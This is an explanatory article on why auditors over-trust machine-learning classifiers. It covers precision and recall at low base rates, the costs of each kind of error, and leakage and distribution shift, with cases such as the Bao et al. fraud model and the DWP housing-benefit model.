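# Auditors' over-trust in machine-learning classifiers: why accuracy is overestimated and what to check before use

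## What do auditors use classifiers for, and how is their performance measured?

Auditors examine the accounts of companies and public bodies, and they now use machine-learning software to help sort transactions or documents in bulk and pick out the ones that deserve a closer look. Much of this software consists of classifiers, which are models that assign each item to a category, such as "high risk" or "not high risk". In practice, every classifier gets some items wrong. Auditors over-trust a classifier when they rely on it more than its measured performance on the task justifies. To judge whether they do, we need to know what the audit requires of the classifier, how often it flags items that are not high risk, and how often it misses items that are.

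### What an audit is for

A financial audit is meant to give readers of a company's financial statements more confidence in them. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to influence economic decisions based on them. The *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of assurance. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 200* (2025) has since replaced that edition.

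Auditors assess risk by working out where a misstatement is likely, then gather evidence to find out whether one is actually there. Suppose the managers of a furniture chain earn a bonus if annual sales reach a target. When assessing risk, the auditor may conclude that December revenue is likely to be misstated. The auditor then gathers evidence by checking individual December sales against orders, delivery notes and bank receipts. Firms use software for both jobs, according to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which examined how the six largest firms certify their automated tools as reliable and suitable for audits.

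The evidence usually comes from a sample, because a large company posts too many transactions to check by hand. The auditor tests some of the items, chosen so that every item has a chance of selection, and projects the result onto the rest. If the sampled invoices overstate their value by 1%, the simplest method assumes that the whole population does too. In 2023 the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that sampling was still prevalent at seven large firms, despite their spending on newer tools. It also found that firms typically want 90–95% confidence that a balance is not materially misstated if they rate its risk as significant, but only 33–50% if they rate the risk as low. If a tool wrongly leads an auditor to rate a balance as low-risk, the auditor will therefore also do less of the testing that might have exposed the mistake.

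Sampling works well for errors that are spread through the accounts, but badly for a handful of frauds. If 5 entries out of 10,000 are fraudulent and the auditor draws 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 3%. This is the main reason to want a tool that examines every entry and flags the suspicious ones.

Auditors feel the need for classifiers most when they examine journal entries. A journal entry records a transaction in a company's books, with a date, a description, and debit and credit amounts that must balance. Entries change account balances directly, so a manager may be able to inflate profit just by typing one in. In *Audit Focus* (2025), staff of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), list the usual signs of a fraudulent entry. It may use a seldom-used account, come from someone who does not normally make entries, appear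 at the end of the period with little explanation, or contain round numbers. Auditors have long filtered journals by such rules, and machine learning extends the search to patterns that nobody has written down as a rule.

### Three kinds of tool

A classifier learns from labels, which are the recorded correct answers for past items, such as "this invoice was wrong", by finding patterns that separate the wrong items from the rest. An auditor with several years of checked invoices could train one to flag, or mark for attention, new invoices that resemble the bad ones. In ICAEW's *The possibilities and limitations of machine learning* (2022), David Lyford-Tilley of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales judged the technique good at sorting new data into a fixed set of categories when there is plenty of past data. He thought it much weaker when the right answer is something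 that did not appear in the training data. This is a problem for fraud detection because a new scheme may not look like the old ones.

Clustering needs no labels. The software groups similar items, and a person then has to work out what the groups mean. An auditor might cluster a year's sales by size, timing and customer, notice a small group that fits none of the company's ordinary lines of business, and ask about it.

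Anomaly detection marks items that are unusual relative to the rest of the data, though they are not necessarily wrong or fraudulent. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an audit firm runs such a tool over the journals of a listed retailer. The firm also keeps running its old rules, because if a company consistently posts transactions to an odd account, those transactions are not unusual for that company and the tool may not flag them. Each journal gets a combined weighting from the rules and the model, and the team must follow up every journal weighted above a set level.

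In the example, the tool flags some journals because their values are uncommon for entries with that description at that time of day. The team checks these values and finds them correct. It then checks the other journals with the same description, which the tool had treated as normal, and finds that these are the faulty records because someone had entered the wrong description. The transactions themselves are genuine.

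Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do some of this sorting too. They can work from written instructions where an ordinary classifier would need labelled examples. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) mentions a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant passages. Even if the tool does this perfectly, an auditor may mistake its output for a summary of the whole contract and not look for other obligations in it.

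The same guidance gives a longer example about revenue. The language model reads each contract and extracts terms that may signal risk, such as refunds or contingent payments. It then evaluates the passages that require judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. An ordinary calculation turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. This process functions as a classifier. By default, nobody reviews how each contract was sorted, so a risky contract with a low score may well go untested.

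### Who uses them

Three groups of auditors use classifiers. External auditors work for independent firms and give an opinion on an organisation's accounts. Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine and check its controls and processes. Public-sector auditors, such as national audit offices, examine how governments spend money.

Adoption figures are high for all of them, although none of the surveys counts classifiers separately. Among external auditors and accountants, IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 professionals in which 66% said AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in some functions, or in pilot projects. The software vendor Caseware sponsored the survey, and the 66% overstates actual use because it also counts strategies and pilots.

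In internal audit, the research company Gartner (2026) polled 161 chief audit executives in May 2026, and 93% reported some use of AI, but only 15% of their departments had defined, organised uses for it. In a second Gartner (2026) poll, of 743 audit professionals, 60% reported using generative AI to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, 35% for risk assessment and planning, and 30% for audit testing. Most of the 93% may therefore use AI more for writing than for classification.

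For the OECD working paper *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, Heyaca and Pallotta consulted 15 public-sector institutions and found anomaly detection among the emerging uses. Digital Watch reports in *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale* that 87% have at least one AI tool in production, which would be 13 of the 15. Many of those tools are small or still in testing, and Heyaca and Pallotta describe adoption as at an early stage.

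### Measuring performance on 100 invoices

Take 100 invoices, of which 10 are bad, and suppose that we know which ones because someone has checked all of them by hand. A classifier gives each invoice a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above 0.5. A table known as a confusion matrix compares the flags with the truth:

| | Really bad | Really good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
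| Not flagged | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

In this example, the tool raises four false alarms and misses two bad invoices. All the usual measures come from the four numbers in the middle of the table.

Accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly, which is 8 plus 86 out of 100, or 94%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, which is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of bad items that the tool flags, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good items that the tool leaves unflagged, which is 86 out of 90, or 96%. The base rate is the share of bad items in the whole population, here 10%. It is a property of the invoices rather than the classifier, but it strongly affects precision, which can fall sharply when bad items are rare.

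So the tool is 94% accurate on this set of invoices, but it is also wrong about a third of those it flags. A seller will naturally prefer to quote the accuracy figure.

Precision is also easier for an auditor to measure than recall. An auditor who follows up all 12 flags will learn the precision. Recall also depends on the two missed invoices, which are among the 88 that the tool didn't flag. Auditors have no reason to open those 88, so the bottom row of the table stays unknown unless someone tests a sample of them. Auditors therefore notice poor precision quickly, because it wastes their time, but a tool with poor recall can seem excellent to them for years.

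The score above which the tool flags an item is the threshold, and somebody has to choose it. Here is the same classifier with the same scores, at three different settings:

| Threshold | Items flagged | Bad items among them | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 24 | 9 | 38% | 90% | 83% | 84% |

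Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls, because the extra flags go to items that looked less suspicious. The row with the highest accuracy is the strict setting, which misses half of the bad invoices, more than any other setting. An auditor who picked the threshold by accuracy alone would pick that setting.

The right threshold depends on how serious it would be to miss an item compared with spending an hour on a false alarm, and on what other tests the auditor will run. In its contract example, the FRC says that a lower threshold makes the tool more effective at identifying higher-risk items, other things being equal. This is true if effectiveness means recall, but a lower threshold also gives the auditor more contracts to test, and a growing share of them are harmless.

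Results depend so much on the threshold that developers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on it. The AUC is the chance that a random bad item scores above a random good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. But even from a high AUC, an auditor cannot work out how many bad items the tool will miss at the threshold in use.

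### What counts as over-trust

Reliance is what an auditor does, or leaves undone, because of the tool. An auditor who uses the classifier at the 0.5 setting, investigates the 12 flagged invoices and signs off the other 88 as clean is acting as if recall were 100%, when measured recall is 80%. This is over-trust, even if the auditor thinks the software is mediocre and skipped the other invoices only because the deadline was close.

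Having a high opinion of a tool is different from over-trusting it. A colleague may find the same classifier brilliant and recommend it to everyone, but she does not over-trust it if she still draws a sample from the 88 unflagged invoices. The distinction matters for research because a questionnaire about trust records opinions, which may not match what auditors do. An auditor can also have a low opinion of a classifier and still rely on it too much.

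Heavy use of a classifier is not a fault in itself. The FRC accepts that less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool has produced consistently good output in testing and staff know how to use it. An auditor may be justified in relying heavily on a classifier with a measured recall of 99% on comparable invoices. Rechecking every invoice by hand would waste the client's money.

The performance measure has to fit the way auditors rely on the classifier. High precision justifies taking the flagged items seriously, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. One misuse the FRC foresees in its contract example is that auditors may believe they have no responsibilities towards the contracts the tool did not select. A firm can make the same error if it overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts, and therefore how much assurance the whole procedure provides. Every team could then follow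 the firm's instructions exactly and still rely on the tool too much.

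## Why can a tool that is 99% accurate be wrong about most of what it flags?

In the invoice example, one invoice in ten was bad, but bad journal entries may be far rarer. Suppose a company posts 100,000 entries in a year and 50 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.05%. The auditor runs a classifier with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99%, both higher than the invoice tool's at its 0.5 threshold.

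The tool flags 45 of the 50 bad entries and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 99,950 good entries, which comes to about 1,000:

| | Really bad | Really good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,950 | 98,955 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,045 flags are right, so precision is about 4%. Yet the tool classifies 98,995 of the 100,000 entries correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. An auditor who took the accuracy figure to mean that 99% of the flags are right would overestimate precision by a factor of more than twenty.

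The tool's accuracy is high because nearly all the entries are good and it doesn't flag most of them. A tool that flagged nothing would miss all 50 bad entries, but its accuracy would be even higher, at 99.95%, because it would be right about the 99,950 good ones.

To improve precision substantially, the developer has to cut false alarms. With a specificity of 99.9%, the tool would flag about 100 good entries instead of 1,000, and precision would rise to about 31%. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would catch the last five bad entries but lift precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%.

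### Working out precision with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of something given new evidence. Here the evidence is a flag, and we want the precision *p*, the probability that a flagged entry is bad. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity.

If we pick an entry at random, the chance that it is bad and the tool flags it is *b* × *r*. The chance that it is good and the tool flags it anyway is (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*). Precision is the chance of a correct flag divided by the chance of any flag:

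*p* = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*))

In the example, *br* is 0.0005 × 0.9, or 0.00045, and (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*) is 0.9995 × 0.01, or 0.009995. Dividing 0.00045 by the sum of the two gives 4.3%.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before the tool runs, the odds that an entry is bad are 1 to 1,999. A flag multiplies those odds by *r* / (1 − *s*), which is 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. The new odds are 90 to 1,999, or about 1 to 22. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that the entry is still probably fine. At the same recall, specificity would have to be about 99.955% for half of the flags to be right.

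Here is the same tool, with its recall and specificity unchanged, at four base rates:

| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 98.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 48% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 4% | 99.0% | 99.95% |

Precision falls sharply as bad items become rarer, while accuracy rises slightly. An auditor therefore cannot apply one client's precision figure to another unless bad items are about equally common at both.

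Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect on real data. Their detector scans US stock-index futures for sharp price jumps, which it treats as signs of an official economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked its flags against the official calendars. Where every date had an announcement, precision was 100%. Where 82% of dates had one, it was 91%, and where only 10.5% did, it was 18%. A user who averaged the two high figures would have expected about 95% on the last set, whereas Bayes' rule predicts 17.7%.

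The test that produced the perfect score could not reveal false alarms, because it included only dates on which something had happened. The researchers calculated that the detector flags about 36% of dates on which nothing happened.

Research on financial misstatement has often had a similar flaw. *Financial misstatement detection* (Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed models that predict which annual reports contain a misstatement. Many earlier studies had tested their models on equal numbers of misstated and clean reports, in some cases just 38 of each, and most had reported accuracy. Of the 32,443 US company reports in the review's own data, only about 1% contained a known misstatement. When misstatements are that rare, a model that looks excellent on a half-and-half sample can still be wrong about most of the reports it flags.

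Researchers sometimes announce a high "accuracy" that is really an AUC, or the accuracy they would get if half of all cases were positive, as Eric Siegel describes in Scientific American's *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus*. In one study, the advertised 91% was the AUC of a model that looked for members of a rare group. Siegel says that if the developers tuned that model to find two thirds of the group in the general population, more than half of its positive predictions would be wrong. An auditor who hears an accuracy figure should therefore ask what the seller measured and on what mix of cases.

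### What an absence of flags shows

The opposite error is to treat the lack of a flag as proof that an entry is good. In the example, 98,950 of the 98,955 unflagged entries are good, or 99.995%. That percentage is high mainly because 99.95% of all the entries were good before anyone ran the tool. If a tool flagged entries at random, about 99.95% of the unflagged entries would still be good.

The chance that an entry is bad drops from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000 if the tool doesn't flag it. That is reassuring about any single entry, but the auditor is giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and five bad entries are still in them. Recall is the share of bad entries the tool catches, regardless of the amounts involved. If those five each inflate revenue by £2 million and the other 45 are small expense errors, the tool has caught 90% of the bad entries but missed nearly all of the misstatement.

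A tool with a specificity of 99% should raise about 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 honest entries. If it flags nothing, somebody probably loaded the wrong file or set the threshold too high.

The recall figure is also an average over the bad items the developers knew about. The M-Score, a formula devised by the accounting professor Daniel Beneish, combines eight measures from a company's accounts and flags the company as a likely manipulator if the total is above −1.78. Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, lists some important misses alongside the successes. The formula put the probability of manipulation in WorldCom's 2001 accounts at 0.4%, but WorldCom turned out to be one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. The formula also did not flag the British contractor Carillion on its 2016 figures, and the company collapsed in 2018.

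As with the 88 unflagged invoices, finding out how much a tool has missed requires a sample. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses statistical samples of benefit claims to estimate how much it overpays. Sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), and DWP estimated that it had overpaid 3.2% of the total.

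### What each kind of error costs

Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what the errors cost. In the journal example, the auditor checks about 1,000 good entries to find 45 bad ones, or about 22 false alarms for each bad entry found. Ignoring the cost of investigating the bad entries, the tool is worth using if missing a bad entry costs more than 22 times as much as checking a good one. If a check costs £50 and a miss costs £5,000, the auditor spends £50,000 on false alarms and avoids £225,000 of losses. If a miss costs only £1,000, the auditor spends the same £50,000 to avoid £45,000 of losses, so it would be cheaper not to use the tool.

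The same reasoning can set the threshold. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial-risk models, uses the formula *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>), where *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of an unnecessary investigation and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of a missed fraud or breach. With costs of £50 and £5,000, the auditor should look at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two errors cost the same. The formula also requires well-calibrated scores, so that, for example, about 5% of the items scored 0.05 are bad. Many classifiers' raw scores are not well calibrated.

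Some users start from the workload instead. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) examines payments, about 0.1% of which are laundering, and each alert takes an analyst about an hour. At that base rate, the journal tool would raise about 109 alerts per 10,000 payments, and 9 of them would be right. The Rwandan study uses the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of alerts are right, then reports how much laundering the model still catches. That suits a team with few analysts but is riskier for an auditor, who may have to answer for whatever the tool missed.

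### Do fraud models pay for themselves?

In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2021) estimated the cost of these errors for seven models that predict which companies' accounts are fraudulent. The models include the M-Score and the later F-Score. Even the best models raised more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught.

The method counts only what changes when somebody uses the model. A missed fraud leaves the user no worse off than without the model. A correct flag saves the user the cost of missing that fraud, and a false alarm adds a cost. Beneish and Vorst estimated these amounts separately for auditors, investors and regulators.

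Beneish estimates that auditors save an average of $156 million for each fraud they detect and lose an average of $1.2 million for each false alarm. The data cover 1979 to 2016 and contain about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 observations of non-fraudulent ones. A model that catches 70% of the frauds and wrongly flags 40% of the non-fraudulent observations produces 217 detected frauds and 54,400 false alarms. The detected frauds save auditors $33.85 billion, but the false alarms cost them $65.28 billion.

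On those averages, catching one fraud saves as much as about 130 false alarms cost, but this model raises about 250 false alarms for each fraud it catches. The averages are only a rough guide, because a few enormous frauds pull them up. The median saving is $6.5 million and the median false alarm costs $0.3 million, so catching a typical fraud saves only as much as about 22 false alarms cost.

Beneish and Vorst concluded that all seven models were too costly for auditors, even among companies that were unusually likely to misreport. Investors gained from the M-Score, and from the F-Score at higher cut-offs. They gained from the other models only in the riskiest groups of companies. Regulators gained from several models, because they can limit the cost of false alarms by capping the number of investigations they open.

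Auditors are less free to ignore a flag. Vlahakis (2022) reports in *M-Score model remains most viable means of predicting corporate fraud* that they would have to investigate every flagged company carefully. Beneish recalls that lawyers at Arthur Andersen and other large audit firms resisted such models because they feared litigation over false alarms. The newer models nearly doubled the M-Score's success rate but also raised far more false alarms.

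I would not treat these results as the last word.

The comparison favours a formula that one of its two authors invented, and its result depends on which frauds came to light. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* examines whether the known cases are all of the fraud or only a small part of it. If some frauds stay hidden, some of the 54,400 "false" alarms were correct. At the average costs above, about 200 hidden frauds among them would be enough for the model to break even. That assumes a hidden fraud costs the auditor as much as an exposed one, which is doubtful because nobody sues over a fraud that stays hidden.

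Taylor, in *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, objects more generally that accounting researchers typically give far more weight to false alarms than to misses, and that this limits how widely their work applies. Beneish and Vorst avoid that problem by estimating the costs of both errors, but their estimates are for accusing a whole company. A false alarm about one journal entry may take the auditor a few minutes, so a journal-entry tool can be worth using at a precision that would be too low for a company-level model.

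### The housing-benefit model

The DWP uses a model to choose which Housing Benefit claims local councils should review. It predicts the chance that a claimant's circumstances have changed without the council knowing. Failing to report a change may be an innocent mistake rather than fraud. *A9/2020* (2020), a DWP circular to councils, reported on a 2019 pilot in 16 of them. Reviews changed the claimant's entitlement in 64% of high-risk cases and 22% of medium-risk cases. The DWP concluded that the model was a good predictor and offered councils £21.43 per review.

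The model performed much worse in use. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained three years of the department's data, and its report *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* says that only 34% of reviews changed a payment. The model had flagged almost 380,000 people who were receiving the right amount. The group says this was 200,000 more than expected, based on a pilot success rate of 68%. The circular gives that rate as 64%, which would make the excess closer to 170,000.

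Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) puts the cost of pointless checks at about £4.4 million. At £21.43 per review, that would pay for about 205,000 reviews, so the estimate seems to cover only the unexpected ones. Reviewing all 380,000 correct claims would have cost about £8 million.

The department justifies the scheme by the money it loses to fraud and error. The DWP's *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2023) told councils that these losses remained a major concern, and the department went on funding the reviews, which continue in 2026/27. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells claimants that being selected does not mean the council suspects them of hiding a change, but that the council will suspend their claim if they do not complete the review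 within a month. The £21.43 does not include what a suspension costs a claimant who had done nothing wrong.

A success rate of 34% might still be worthwhile, but to judge that we would need the success rate of reviews chosen at random. The DWP made that comparison for another model, which flags potentially fraudulent requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department found the model about three times as effective as random selection and judged its continued use "reasonable and proportionate". The department also found that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, so its false alarms fell disproportionately on those groups.

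### When 4% is good enough

The best defence of the journal tool is that it finds bad entries with far less checking than random selection. Its precision of 4.3% is about 86 times the base rate, so an auditor using it checks about 23 flagged entries for each bad one found, compared with about 2,000 entries picked at random. Finding 45 of the 50 bad entries by random selection would mean testing about 90,000 entries.

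So low precision is tolerable if the auditor treats a flag as a reason for a quick second look. At three minutes each, the 1,045 flagged entries would take about 52 hours to check, which may be reasonable for a large audit. The same precision would be unacceptable if each flag led to an accusation or a week of enquiries.

The auditor may not reliably tell the 45 bad entries from the 1,000 good ones on the second look. If the auditor wrongly clears a third of those 45, the tool and the auditor together catch 30 of the 50 bad entries, and the effective recall is 60% instead of 90%. Long runs of false alarms make this more likely, because people who have cleared hundreds of harmless items may start to ignore the real ones. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) calls this danger alarm fatigue.

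## Why does measured performance fall when a classifier meets new data?

A tool's recall and specificity often drop when an auditor uses it on new data, although the journal example kept them constant. A developer measures performance on a test set, a batch of labelled items kept out of training, and the auditor then runs the tool on different items. The auditor can expect similar results only if the test items resemble the new ones, the labels are right, and nothing in the test revealed the answers.

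Accounting-fraud prediction is a good place to see what goes wrong, because researchers have argued in public over one prominent model and its data.

### A fraud model that beat its rivals

*Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) presents a model for predicting which American companies' accounts were fraudulent. Its labels came from enforcement releases, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes when it takes action over misreported accounts. The data contain 146,045 company-years, each of which is one company's accounts for one year. The releases cover 964 of them, or about 0.7%.

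Earlier models mostly used financial ratios chosen by experts, while Bao and colleagues used 28 raw figures from the accounts, such as total assets, sales and debt. Their method, RUSBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which concentrates on the cases that earlier trees got wrong. For each tree, it randomly discards most of the company-years without fraud so that they don't far outnumber the few with fraud. The final score combines the results of all the trees.

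The researchers tested the model on each year from 2003 to 2008, training it only on earlier years. For the 2003 test, they trained it on data from 1991 to 2001. They left a gap between the training and test years because a fraud takes about two years, on average, to be discovered.

The researchers compared models by AUC and by NDCG@k, a score from 0 to 1 that covers only the top of a model's ranking and gives more credit for frauds nearer the top. *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) explains that they looked at the top 1% because regulators cannot investigate everyone a model flags.

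RUSBoost had an AUC of 0.725, against 0.672 for logistic regression, the usual statistical method in this field. In the 1% of company-years ranked most likely to be fraudulent, RUSBoost found 16 fraudulent ones and logistic regression found 9. RUSBoost's precision was therefore 4.5%, which is low but almost seven times the rate of fraud in the full dataset.

### Leakage

Leakage is information in a model's training or test data that the model would not have in real use. Frauds that last several years can easily introduce it.

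Suppose a company falsifies its accounts from 2000 to 2004. Its 2000 and 2001 accounts are in the training data, labelled "fraud", and its 2003 accounts are in the test data. A company's assets and debts often change little in two years, so the model can flag the 2003 accounts because they resemble the 2001 accounts. This would not work in real use, because in 2003 nobody had yet labelled the 2001 accounts as fraudulent.

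Bao and colleagues knew about this problem and had a remedy. If a fraud spanned the training and test periods, their software changed its training years to "not fraud". The researchers knew these labels were wrong, but used them because those years would have looked free of fraud to someone at the time. The software found the spanning frauds by matching the identification number of each enforcement case.

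In *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, Walker (2021) reran the published code and found that the remedy had missed some cases. Of the 413 cases, 17 had two identification numbers. These companies had a year missing from the data, and the researchers had given them a different number after the gap. The software therefore found no match and left the earlier years labelled as fraud. One of the 17 was the car-parts maker Delphi, whose fraud ran from 2000 to 2004.

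Those 17 cases accounted for 10 of the model's 16 hits. Walker restored the original numbers, changed nothing else, and got 9 hits. Precision fell from 4.5% to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.63% that the original paper reported for logistic regression.

The researchers at first stood by their results in Bao, Ke and colleagues' *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*. They objected, among other things, that Walker had not readjusted the number of trees after changing the training data. In 2022 they published an erratum. It said that about 10% of the spanning cases had kept their fraud labels in training and that this had helped the model. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, sets out the scores before and after. Two of the corrected figures for logistic regression below follow from the percentage differences he gives:

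| | RUSBoost, published | RUSBoost, corrected | Logistic regression, published | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.723 | 0.672 | about 0.671 |
| NDCG@k, top 1% | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.028 | about 0.027 |
| Hits in the top 1% | 16 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The AUC barely moved, because it compares every fraud with every honest company-year and the leak affected only a few of them. But those few were at the top of the list, the part an investigator would use, and the score there fell by half. RUSBoost still ranks companies better overall. In the top 1% it no longer has a clear lead. It finds two more frauds than logistic regression, but its NDCG@k is lower, presumably because logistic regression places the frauds it finds higher in the ranking.

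The cause of the error is still disputed. The erratum calls it a coding error, while Walker (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, says the code worked and the fault was in the dataset. The journal investigated possible misconduct and closed the case. Its reviewers said that nobody had definitively established misconduct. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, complains that the inquiry never examined the error. Klein is not neutral, because he edits the journal that published Walker's articles.

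Peer reviewers missed the leak, and Walker could find it only because the researchers had published their data and code. An auditor who buys a tool may not get its data or code.

### Copies in the test set

A cruder kind of leakage occurs when the same items end up in both the training and the test data. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023) reported that their model could tell hits from flops with 97% accuracy, based on the recorded reactions of 33 listeners to 24 songs. A simple linear model reached 69% on those data. To reach 97%, they added synthetic records and then applied machine learning.

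Researchers at Princeton University found that the original team had turned its 24 songs into 10,000 records, about 400 per song, before dividing them into training and test sets. The test set was therefore full of records made from the same songs as the training records. A model could score well by recognising the songs, without learning anything about what makes a hit. When the Princeton researchers corrected this mistake, accuracy was little better than random. They also showed that 100% accuracy was possible on the synthetic data.

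A developer of audit software could easily do the same. Someone with only 50 known bad journal entries might generate synthetic ones from them to give the model more to learn from, and only then set some aside for testing. Recurring entries are a risk even without synthetic data. If a company posts the same faulty rent payment every month, a random split will put some months in the training set and others in the test set.

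Leakage is common in research. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered earlier reviews and found that leakage affected 294 papers in 17 fields. Its example from civil-war prediction shows how leakage makes models look better than they are. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts include only papers in which somebody looked for errors and found them, so they don't measure the share of all papers affected. That share could be lower than the counts suggest, or higher in fields where nobody has checked.

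### Later news of a fraud

A large language model's training text can also contain the test answers. Suppose a researcher gives a current model WorldCom's 2001 accounts and asks whether they look fraudulent. The training text almost certainly includes articles and court records about the scandal. The model may output "yes" because of those, and the test would count that as correct even if the model had detected nothing suspicious in the accounts.

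Removing the company's name helps but may not be enough, because the industry, the year and a few exact revenue figures can identify a large company, especially if newspapers repeated those figures when the fraud came out. The accounts can also leak later information. If the company corrected its figures after the audit and the database stores only the corrected version, the model uses numbers that didn't exist when the auditor signed.

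Ordinary classifiers can have a similar problem with their labels. Gow cites an early draft of the Bao paper that put the average gap between a fraud and its enforcement release at five years. The published paper leaves only two years between the training and test data, on the grounds that the first news of a fraud usually comes out sooner. But the labels come from the releases, so someone building the model in 2003 would have lacked many of the labels it learned from, even with the erratum's corrections.

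The cleanest test of a language model uses only frauds that became public after its training text ends, but it is slow. If the text ends in 2025 and the SEC takes five years to act, the labels for that year's accounts won't be reasonably complete until about 2030, and by then the audit firm will probably have replaced the model. A researcher could instead test a model trained only on text from before the frauds became public, although it may be weaker than the one auditors use.

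The risk is smaller for a client's journal entries, since they are rarely published. It is greater if the developer tests the tool on a public dataset, because the answers may also be online.

### Distribution shift

Even with no leakage, a test measures only how well the tool performs on items like those tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was tested on and the data it is used on.

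Workado, an American company, advertised 98% accuracy for a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting text such as marketing copy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) says the tool was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

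If that test contained only AI-generated text, 53% is the tool's recall, and the figure doesn't show how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing. Either way, customers got a much worse tool than they had paid for. In August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 for a final order that bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence.

An audit tool faces the same risk whenever the next client differs from the clients it was tested on. A classifier trained on manufacturers' journals may flag ordinary entries at a bank, because large late-night transfers between accounts are rare in its training data. The tool can also go out of date at a single client. When the company buys a competitor, changes its accounting software or starts selling by subscription, entries that used to be unusual can become routine. Frauds change as well, since a manager who knows that auditors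 look for round numbers can avoid them.

The fraud model caught fewer fraudulent companies over time. The version that Bao and colleagues published flagged about 60 companies a year and correctly identified 8 in 2003, 4 in 2004, 2 in 2005, 1 each in 2006 and 2007, and none in 2008. This decline is consistent with a shift in how companies commit fraud. Walker's corrected run starts lower, with 4 correct in 2003, but also ends with none.

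### Labels that record only the frauds someone caught

Another possible explanation for the decline is that the SEC was catching fewer frauds. Bao and colleagues ended their sample in 2008 because regulators reduced enforcement from about 2009, leaving more frauds undetected. If enforcement was already weaker for the later test years, some of the 60 companies flagged in 2008 may have committed fraud that was never detected. The data cannot show whether this happened, because an undetected fraud has the same label as an honest set of accounts.

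Gow points out that the model predicts enforcement releases, which is narrower than predicting fraud. For example, two senior Enron executives went to prison after the company's accounting scandal, but Gow found no release directed at Enron itself, perhaps because it was already bankrupt.

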